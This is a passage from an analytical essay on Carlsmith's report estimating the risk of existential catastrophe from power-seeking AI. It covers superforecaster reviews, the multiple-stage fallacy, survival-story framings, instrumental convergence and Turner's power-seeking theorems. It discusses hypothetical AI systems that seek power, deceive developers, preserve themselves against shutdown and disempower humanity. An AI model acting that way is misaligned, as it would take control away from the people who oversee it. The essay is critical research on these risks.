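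That is sensible advice, but it makes the rule much harder to enforce. The limits apply only to someone who responds to evidence from a coherent starting point, so anyone whose credence climbs too fast can say that the starting point was a mistake. A single doubling doesn't show whether someone has broken the rule, since the rule allows up to a 50% chance of one. Over a long series, honest corrections should sometimes lower the estimate, unless the person started with a bias in one direction and has found it. Carlsmith claims to have found such a bias in his gut feelings, which are slow to change. His published totals so far include one clear rise and no fall.

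Part of the rise may have been noise, since his central estimate already swung between about 1% and 10% with his mood. Those swings can't have been responses to evidence. A rational credence of 1% has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10%, so the chance of three such climbs, with a return to 1% after each of the first two, is less than one in a thousand. Carlsmith suggests, again following Grace, that a person may be able to keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, and that their estimate depends on which ones. If so, a published figure is a sample from a range, and a figure just above 10% was close to the top of the range he had already described.

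### What the superforecasters thought

The second test was an independent review of Carlsmith's report by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over a year or so. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker attached to a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022. After the exchange collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the review through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment.

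Twenty-one superforecasters read Carlsmith's report, wrote reviews and gave a probability for each premise, working alone at first. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another as a team, and other superforecasters added their judgements. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's last forecast. The survey also covered whether multiplying the premise probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the total directly, which is a worry about the choice of premises.

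| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product, Carlsmith | Running product, superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

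The superforecasters' median probability for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This gap isn't necessarily an error, because the person with the median view on one premise may have an extreme view on another.

They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that APS systems would be feasible, in demand and much harder to align than to misalign, twice the chance he gave. But they were more optimistic about what would happen next. They thought people would probably prevent failures costing a trillion dollars, and would almost certainly stop such failures from growing into a permanent loss of control. Replacing only the disempowerment estimate in his 2021 calculation with their 5% cuts the total from 5.1% to 0.6%.

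The opposite exchange combines the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises with Carlsmith's 2021 credences for the last three, which gives 10.3%. He announced his estimate of over 10% a year before their final round, so he can't have taken it from them. But someone who deferred to the superforecasters only where they gave higher probabilities than he did would have seen their study as confirming his revised estimate.

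The superforecasters' answers to some additional questions narrow the gap. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible. The systems and periods differ, so one can't just subtract one figure from the other. Carlsmith also doubted that the difference in definitions was large enough to explain why the superforecasters gave APS systems 80% and general intelligence only 40%. Still, when asked about the danger in a single step and over a longer period, they didn't seem to consider it negligible.

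### Would the same reply have met any result?

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved "somewhat" towards the superforecasters, though not heavily. The arguments in their reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on distant events, where their record was less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He saw even less reason to defer on the last premise, because he regarded it as largely a matter of ethics.

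The ethical point is fair but makes little difference. Using Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise, instead of the superforecasters' median, raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The dispute is mostly about whether disempowerment will happen.

Anyone can claim to be unpersuaded, but Carlsmith published links to the reviews, so readers can judge whether he missed something. However, he conceded that much of the disagreement might be about how heavily to weigh familiar considerations, which is hard to argue about and may be where good forecasters have their greatest advantage. If so, we would expect unpersuasive reviews from people whose estimates are better than their explanations, and Carlsmith's being unpersuaded is a weaker reason to discount the reviewers' estimates.

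His doubt about their record has independent support. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated various risks to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In their post on the AI results, Hadshar and the institute warned that there is limited evidence that superforecasters stay accurate on technical subjects, over long periods, or about unprecedented events. People who were better at predicting other participants' answers also tended to give lower risks, which might be evidence for the low numbers. But the superforecasters' advantage came mainly from predicting one another, and they may have done so because they knew their own small community well.

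A doubt about credentials should apply whichever way the forecasts point. If the superforecasters had said 30%, their inexperience with distant events would have been an equally good reason to discount that. Carlsmith accepted this, writing that to the extent a higher number from them would have made him more confident, he had to become less confident now. Someone protecting a conclusion would have had reason to leave that out. The researcher in the invented case violated the same principle when she changed her likelihoods after seeing the results.

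Carlsmith's claim that he had already allowed for the disagreement is the hardest to assess, but it can be legitimate. Suppose that before the study his estimate was 12%, and he thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would give a lower one. If that result lowers his estimate to 11%, the opposite result must raise it to 16%, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal his original estimate (0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 16% = 12%). The disagreement he expected therefore moves him only a little, although agreement would have moved him much more.

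Carlsmith's 2021 statement that he tried to correct for the unusual worry among his friends and colleagues is some evidence that he made the allowance beforehand. But he recorded no number, and he admitted that he hadn't forecast the superforecasters' answer, though he thought he would have guessed that it would be lower. How much lower matters, because someone who expected 4% and then read 1% has learned something she hadn't allowed for. Without a recorded guess, a person can say "I expected that" about a result of any size, provided it comes from people already known to be sceptical.

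Readers also cannot tell how far Carlsmith moved, because he published only a minimum, which conceals almost any response to contrary evidence until the estimate falls below it. If he had been at exactly 10% and had given the superforecasters a tenth of the weight in an average, he would have dropped to 9.1% and could no longer have said "over 10%". If he had started at 20%, he could have given them a third of the weight and still been close to 14%.

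### Correction or protection?

Carlsmith did much of what an honest forecaster should do. He left the old credences in the report, so readers could see that they didn't produce the new total. He blamed his own judgement and described the fault in enough detail for others to look for it in themselves. He also published the superforecasters' results next to his own, including the premises on which they differed most. In the 2023 essay he criticised someone who shared his worry about AI for saying that he would accept evidence for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A person following a negative heuristic might well have defended that remark.

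A critic could object that Carlsmith has twice favoured his general sense of the danger over a calculation that gave a lower number. In 2022 he doubled his estimate because of an untested forecast of his own fear. In 2023 he mostly kept to his sense of the danger, and the considered judgement of more than twenty superforecasters with good records changed his estimate by too little to show. He did not publish a new credence for any premise on either occasion.

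If the risk really is above 10%, a person who sees this clearly will raise a total of 5% and resist a total of 1%, just as someone protecting a conviction would. Two episodes can't show which of these Carlsmith was doing. They do suggest that by 2022 he was reaching his estimate more directly, by judging how likely people are to keep control of machines much more capable than themselves, and using the six credences only to check and explain it.

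He isn't certain of that judgement, since his estimate leaves plenty of room for a good outcome. He also did not adopt a rule of always blaming something else. In the essay he listed developments that might reassure someone who doubts the danger, such as a long halt in AI progress, better tools for reading a system's internal workings, or years without signs of deception. He did not say how far any of them would lower his own number. For the superforecasters' study, he could have added a sentence in 2022 giving the total he expected from them and what he would conclude if they came in at a quarter of it. Readers could then have worked out whether "somewhat" was enough.

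## Can the choice of premises itself be revised?

Carlsmith gave a credence to each of his six premises, but not to the claim that these were the right six to ask about. If this choice of premises leads people to the wrong total, a reader who only adjusts the numbers may never notice. The decomposition could therefore stay fixed while readers revised every credence in it, much as Newton's laws stayed fixed while astronomers revised the list of planets.

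The arithmetic is sound, but the premises may leave out some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Dividing the question this way may also lead people to worse judgements than dividing it differently or answering it whole. Both are empirical questions, and critics challenged Carlsmith on each.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way people talk themselves into very low probabilities. In his account, which Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, people fail to properly condition each probability on the earlier stages, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely.

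Suppose a forecaster never gives any premise more than 90%, because a higher figure feels overconfident. When she multiplies her probabilities, the result can't exceed about 53% with six premises or 28% with twelve, even if the outcome is certain. Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

Yudkowsky's main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and thought Trump was unlikely to get through them all. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise doesn't show that a low estimate was unreasonable. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably made the mistake of judging the later stages using his original opinion of Trump, instead of the opinion he would have had after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

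An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is a strong campaigner, who has a 90% chance of getting through each of six stages. Otherwise he is a weak one, with a 30% chance at each. His chance of getting through the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. Someone who uses 42% for every stage will give him a 0.5% chance of winning. The correct figure is:

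0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.3⁶ = 0.107

That is about 11%, roughly twenty times higher. A weak candidate would hardly ever survive five stages, so anyone who has seen this one survive them should give him an 89% chance of passing the sixth.

Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so he avoids the crude form of this mistake. The subtler danger is that people change their minds less when they only imagine a surprising event than when they see it. Carlsmith listed this as a possible bias in his report, and he later blamed his low estimate on a similar lag in his gut feelings.

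Some people do put a credence on claims about the method. *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, and its author was 75% confident that the post was largely correct. A reader could use such a figure to correct Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1%. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that the method halved the estimate and a 25% chance that it introduced no bias, her corrected estimate is 0.75 × 10.2% + 0.25 × 5.1%, or 8.9%. The halving is a made-up example, though, and she would need evidence of how far such estimates usually miss.

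Kaufman thinks the method usually helps. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that a person frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replied that he had made every stage conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had decided before building the model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up for cryonics. He added that people often estimate the share of potential customers who will buy by multiplying the rates for each step, which in his experience works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can count how many people complete each step, and no such counts exist for an AI catastrophe.

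Carlsmith argues in his defence that using few premises has dangers too. His report warns that compressing an argument, or forecasting its conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen. In a reply to one reviewer, he imagined someone predicting that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you. Refusing to divide that prediction into parts won't improve the estimate. He thought that every argument really does have a certain number of separate parts, and that a good formulation shows them. A factor that drives several stages, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, should be its own premise.

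This is right, but it gives no way to find the real parts. His six-premise and three-premise totals match closely, but he had tried to keep them consistent, so the match doesn't show that the number of premises made no difference.

### Which outcome needs many things to go right?

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, was the reviewer who received the reply about lightning and sharks. He gave the three premises of Carlsmith's shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless deployment, though he didn't expect it to be harder than every other technical problem people have faced.

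Soares also objected to the form of the argument. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. Six premises then give a total of 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% fell between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. When he filled in the six-premise version himself, he got 69%. He thought this was too low and took the drop from 77% as a sign that the fallacy had affected him too.

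Carlsmith had also reversed his premises in the appendix, so that each described something going well. This did not reassure Soares, because humanity survives in that version if any one of the six things goes well. A forecaster who gives each of them 50% will put survival at 98%. Soares wanted to see an argument in which survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on several things all happening. As an illustration, he listed three things that humanity might need and gave them 50%, 75% and 60%. These were not his real estimates, but they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

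A cautious forecaster could therefore estimate the risk at 2% or 78%, depending on which outcome she divides into stages. Carlsmith replied that survival surely doesn't require everything on such a list. Even a research community that isn't very competent might solve alignment if it turns out to be fairly easy. If people have, say, a 30% chance of surviving when at least one item is missing, survival rises from 22.5% to 46%. Multiplying the items on Soares's list gives only a lower bound on survival, just as Carlsmith's product gives only a lower bound on catastrophe. Neither man can tell from the form of the other's argument how much probability it leaves out.

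Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, thought its framing led readers to ask how people might avoid a catastrophe. He wanted them to ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. He said players of strategy board games often think this way, aiming for positions from which they can expect to win. For example, the main AI developers might agree to slow down while safer AI systems watch for dangerous ones.

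Lifland's main worry was that lasting safety requires that no developer ever deploy an AI system that would take over, while a reader of Carlsmith's premises may picture only one system. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lifland's own credences in the premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%.

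Carlsmith agreed that people need to reach a state in which no one deploys such systems, and that his report could have stressed this more. He resisted making a good future the target because he would then have had to estimate the risks of human misuse and of disasters unrelated to AI. His wording already allows for many developers, since the fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems fail badly. But Lifland's point is about what readers picture when they choose a number, and careful wording may not change that.

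Reversing the argument, by listing many separate routes to an outcome, creates its own bias. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, points out that slightly overestimating each route will make the outcome look likely. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 2%. A forecaster who gives each of them 6% will arrive at 60% instead of 20%. The post adds that in practice people rarely do the sum and just call the case "disjunctive", so nobody can check it.

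### Routes outside the six premises

Carlsmith's allowance for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit his premises was "maybe" one or two percentage points. Added to a product of 5.1%, one point is 16% of the new total and two points are 28%:

1 / (5.1 + 1) = 0.16 and 2 / (5.1 + 2) = 0.28

By Carlsmith's own figures, if a catastrophe of this kind happens by 2070, there is a 72% to 84% chance that all six premises were true. The other 16% to 28% of the risk lies outside the chain. So he did give the decomposition something like a credence, at least about what it leaves out. But he called his allowance for other routes "especially unprincipled" and did not estimate those routes separately.

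In a public discussion of the draft, he explained why he kept it small. The last three premises would be true in almost any power-seeking catastrophe, because it would involve enormous damage, human disempowerment and a ruined future. He also considered the feasibility premise a weak condition. That leaves incentives and alignment as the premises most likely to be false if a catastrophe happened anyway. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk, and he asked critics to name any that did.

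This is a good argument, but a limit of one half is much looser than an allowance of one or two percentage points. If half the risk lay outside the chain, the total would be 10.2%, even with all six credences unchanged.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had begun that part of the discussion by questioning Carlsmith's 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070, which seemed to him remarkably high. He asked what the world would look like if the danger were real, and whether Carlsmith's method would detect it. He argued that if the true answer to a question is yes, a long and careful study shouldn't end up 94% confident that it is no.

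Carlsmith said he was open to his 5% estimate being too low or too high. He would raise it if he saw more evidence against his reasons for hope, or if a large and well-established body of experts, comparable to those who study climate change, agreed on a higher figure. He answered the last part of the objection with an imaginary man called Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. He argued that people should doubt Bob's next prediction even if it turns out to be right.

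Bob's case shows that a low credence in a true claim needn't be a mistake. But everyone can count Bob's failures, whereas Carlsmith had only a general impression that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong. Nobody has compiled the record of predictions that would show how much weight that impression deserves, and Carlsmith conceded that Bensinger's worry might have some merit.

Carlsmith excluded other dangers from his estimate from the start. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" route, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions until some further shock causes a collapse that people can't reverse. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and Carlsmith's extra one or two points don't cover it. Someone could therefore estimate his six premises perfectly and still be badly mistaken about the total danger from AI.

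### What the reviewers disagreed about

A public spreadsheet lists twelve reviewers' estimates beside Carlsmith's. We might expect reviewers who mainly objected to his choice of questions to accept his credences but still reject the total. Carlsmith predicted instead that people who disputed his total would mostly dispute the credences. The table shows four of the reviewers. The product column multiplies the six credences, and the last column gives each person's own overall estimate.

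| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
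| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, is the only one of these whose total is well above his product. A third of his 65% comes from something other than the six credences, and he did say he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. But his total is only 1.5 times his product, while his product is more than a hundred times Garfinkel's. On these figures, Carlsmith's prediction was largely right.

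Many of the reviewers' comments were also about the world. Garfinkel expected capable systems to take longer and thought it might be easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo doubted that people would get suitable warnings or respond well to them. Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a stronger argument that capable agents tend to seek power. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. He attributed most of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

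Estimating each premise separately also reveals disagreements that a single number would hide. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible, but thought their arrival would be dangerous. The anonymous reviewer put feasibility at 90% and high-impact failures at only 10%. If they learned that APS systems had become feasible, and kept their other credences, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the other reviewer's to 2.5%.

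However, the framing can affect the credences. A reviewer who fears that using six premises will make the total too low may raise some of his numbers to compensate, and a disagreement about method will then look like one about evidence. The credences also tend to rise and fall together. Ten reviewers gave usable figures for both the premise that alignment is hard and the premise about disempowerment. The five who gave the alignment premise 65% or more gave disempowerment an average of 76%, while the other five gave it an average of 35%. Each figure for disempowerment already assumes that alignment is hard, so the first answer needn't have affected the second. A general outlook, perhaps about how competently people handle new dangers, may have influenced both.

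Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all complained that this kind of argument makes the risk look too small, and they also gave the three highest totals. They may have noticed a bias that the others missed, or they may have looked for faults in the method because its estimates were far below what they already believed.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could take questions that will be resolved within a year or two and randomly assign forecasters to estimate the whole outcome, a chain of steps towards it, or a chain of steps towards its opposite. The forecasters' scores would show which format misleads people, and in which direction. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report answered in two of these ways and got different totals, but nobody knows the right answer for 2070.

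### Survival stories

Soares and Lifland asked for arguments that begin with survival. Three philosophers have since built one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, assume that AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and consider four things that might:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
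- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. A disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice, so humanity survives if any one slice stops it. They estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance.

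The purpose is partly to change who has to explain themselves. Cappelen and colleagues think stories of survival may be just as speculative as the stories of destruction that sceptics can easily call speculative. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that one of the first two safeguards will stop extremely powerful AI from appearing. To keep the risk below 5%, she must also be more than 75% confident that good goals or human oversight will save people if it does appear. A commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this approach as reversing the usual reasoning.

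Only the order of explanation has changed. Destruction still requires four failures in a row, so a forecaster who gives each a middling probability will still get a low risk. Soares wanted survival to be the outcome that needs a series of successes, but here it needs only one. Cappelen and colleagues note that each premise of a similar argument, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, can be negated to make a survival story. The same could be done with Carlsmith's premises, and the total risk would stay at 5.1% as long as people kept their credences consistent.

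Even so, a new list of premises can make people think about different things. None of Carlsmith's premises is directly about whether governments will ban dangerous research. Someone who expects a ban has to account for it under feasibility, incentives or high-impact failures, depending on when it comes, and may easily count it twice or forget it. In the survival stories, a ban is a separate item, so she has to say how likely it is.

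Leaving a route to catastrophe out of Carlsmith's chain makes its total too low, while leaving a way to survive out of Cappelen and colleagues' list makes their total too high. They accept that one could add "other survival stories" to their four. Their 6.25% also covers a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070 and includes destruction through misuse, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

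A person could still apply both methods to the same kind of catastrophe by the same date. Her credence in the catastrophe can't be lower than the product for the chain or higher than the product for the failed safeguards. If the chain gives 5% and the safeguards give 12%, her estimate should fall between those figures. If the chain gives the higher figure, at least one of her credences is wrong.

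### Doubts about the model itself

An astronomer calculating the position of Uranus in the 1830s could have stated a margin of error for the mass of every known planet, but none of those margins would have measured the chance that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Similarly, Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise reflects his doubt about that premise, but not the chance that he has left out a route or that thinking about AI systems as agents with objectives is the wrong approach.

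Anyone who wants to include that chance has to add it from outside. Let M be the claim that the model is adequate, and C the catastrophe:

P(C) = P(M) × P(C | M) + P(not M) × P(C | not M)

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in Carlsmith's model, which gives her a risk of 5.1%. If she puts the risk at 30% in the case where the model is inadequate, her total estimate is 7.6%. If she puts it at zero in that case, her total is 4.6%. General doubt about a model can therefore raise or lower an estimate. Carlsmith told Soares that he gave some probability to the whole picture of AI systems as rational agents being misguided, and he took this as a reason to worry less.

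The effect is greatest when the model's estimate is extreme. Thorstad's six credences multiply to 0.00002%. If someone with that estimate has a 1% credence that her approach is mistaken, and would put the risk at 5% in that case, this adds 0.05 percentage points, more than two thousand times the original figure. The original figure is so small that it leaves almost no room for such mistakes, which weakens any reply from Thorstad that he had already allowed for them.

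A general allowance can also become too large to be useful. Kaufman found that the first version of his cryonics model had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Bayes' rule can't supply the missing possibilities, because it only redistributes credence among those a person has already considered. Someone who thinks of a new route to catastrophe has to decide how much credence to give it, and how much to take from everything else, before she can update on evidence about it.

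None of this makes Carlsmith's decomposition too certain to revise. The chain rule is certain, but it applies equally to any other list of premises. Carlsmith also allows for routes that his list misses, which shows that he thinks it is incomplete.

He also didn't decide to shield his choice of premises from revision. He invited others to divide the argument into more premises, and told Soares that he hoped to try versions built around factors that might affect several premises at once. He had also been thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely linked to humans losing control than he had allowed. When the product of the probabilities seemed too low in 2022, he went with his own judgment instead. If he had treated the decomposition as a hard core, he would have kept the product and looked for the fault in his own sense of alarm.

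Evidence can only partly test the choice of premises, however. Whether or not a catastrophe occurs by 2070, the outcome would be compatible with both 5% and 15%, and wouldn't show which list of questions produced the better estimate. The experiment with short-term questions would provide some evidence, though results from elections and product launches might not apply to AI. Until someone runs that experiment, critics can make the most progress by naming a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out and saying how likely they think it is.

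## Does the picture behind the premises work as a hard core?

Carlsmith invited readers to change his credences and to rewrite his list of premises. He did not assign a probability to the general view behind both, which he calls the "backdrop". If his argument has a hard core, the backdrop is the most likely candidate.

### Three claims without a credence

The picture begins with the claim that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating. Agency is close to the agentic planning in his definition of an APS system. As evidence, he cites what people have made with these abilities, including Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. He also argues that human brains are far from the limit of what is possible. A neuron fires at most a few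 hundred times a second, whereas a computer's clock can tick two billion times. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons show that the limits of biology needn't apply to a machine, but not that a faster machine would think better.

The second claim is that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". Some writers support this with the example of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans mainly because humans are more intelligent. If chimpanzees could have chosen whether to create humans, they would have had good reason to be careful.

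Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain human dominance better than intelligence does. People will also control much of the process that produces AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith keeps the more modest claim that intelligent agents have already changed the earth dramatically, so more capable ones could do so again, and people may reasonably wonder how well they would control the results.

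The third claim is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that capable planners will by default have reasons to gain and keep power. For Carlsmith, this is what separates AI from other dangerous technologies. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it.

### The case for a hard core

The picture supports most of the premises at once. If intelligent agency is powerful, companies and governments have reasons to build it, and a system that escapes their control could do enormous damage. If capable planners also have reasons to gain power, building safe ones is harder and failures are more likely to grow. A reader who rejected the whole picture would have to lower her credence in at least four premises: incentives, alignment, high-impact failures and disempowerment.

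The picture has also lasted while the arguments around it changed. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, systems that improve themselves, and a single actor dominating the world. He also tries not to rely on the idea that an AI system maximises a mathematical utility function. Yet he says the argument's "basic thrust" has been "pretty constant" for him.

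He even sketches a way to keep the third claim without the concept of agency, which he thinks may be confused. If a system has reliably produced a certain outcome in many complex situations, people might expect it to do so in a new one. If gaining power is the way to produce that outcome there, they might expect the system to gain power. He admits that this version is weaker if training has selected against visible power-seeking. Still, Lakatos would have seen this as the kind of move Newton's followers made when they replaced their models of the solar system but kept his laws.

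The picture also doesn't depend on the date. Carlsmith writes that his main arguments don't require anyone to build the systems within a particular period. If 2070 passes and nobody can build an APS system, the feasibility premise will have failed, but someone could publish the same six premises with the year 2120 without changing the picture.

### The case against

Carlsmith's picture would legitimately survive 2070 because it is about what would happen if people built certain systems. Similarly, if an engineer claims that a bridge would collapse under a 200-tonne lorry, a century without such a lorry doesn't refute her. This also makes sense of Carlsmith's remark that he would be much less worried about the next half-century if a premise were false, since the danger would then be further away.

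Constancy is also ambiguous, because people may keep a claim either to protect it or because nobody has found good evidence against it. We can tell which by looking at how they treat objections. Carlsmith argues for the picture rather than assuming it, and he raises several objections himself. He says a full account would need to consider whether groups matter more than individuals, and how much of human dominance comes from technology and economic life. He adds that the picture may require AI systems that automate human abilities more fully than his definition of an APS system requires.

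A person could still discuss the picture openly and protect it by counting only the evidence that supports it. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith criticised a speaker who offered to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", objecting that this is "not how it works". Someone following that rule would treat a system's deception of its developers as evidence of danger, but would not treat years of honest behaviour as evidence of safety.

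Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that capable planners tend to seek power. She thinks a striking case has a 30% chance of coming to light in any year if the claim is true, and a misleading one has a 10% chance if it is false. One such case should raise her credence to 0.75. A year without one should lower it to 0.44, and ten such years in a row should lower it to about 0.07, if the chances in each year are independent. Someone who followed the speaker's rule would still have a credence of 0.5 after those ten years.

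If she expected striking cases to be rare even if the claim were true, a year without one would lower her estimate much less, but the small reductions would add up over decades.

### From useful to catastrophic

Instrumental convergence is the part of the picture most open to attack. Carlsmith argues that if an already misaligned APS system makes plans to achieve a faulty objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of useful kinds of power: staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.

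Carlsmith's small-scale example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no direct use for, so that the seekers couldn't use them to get past the hiders' defences. But the game was very simple, and nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour. The researchers seem to have designed it to find out whether the agents would learn to use tools.

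Carlsmith answers the objection that most people don't try to take over anything by saying that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This supports only the conditional claim that agents tend to take power when it is easy enough and nothing else they value stops them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

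1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he is glad to draw a salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people want permanent control over humanity, and most wouldn't want it even if they could have it. The argument for existential risk depends on the third claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but most of the familiar examples support only the first.

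### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give convergence a mathematical basis. They model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

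In an invented example, an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a state in which the agent stays off for good. The second leads to a corridor with three other states, and the agent can settle permanently in any one of them. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 different orders, and the off state gets the highest reward in only six. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore take the second door in the other 18. If the corridor led to 99 states instead of three, the agent should take the second door in 99% of cases.

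Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and V\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward an agent can earn in total from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the example is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such rewards.

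Turner and colleagues prove two general results. First, if the futures an agent can reach from one state include a copy of those it can reach from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Second, if two actions lead to separate regions related in this way, going to the larger region tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that, of all the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger region as favour the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the share from at least half to at least three-quarters for one toy environment. It also suggests that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

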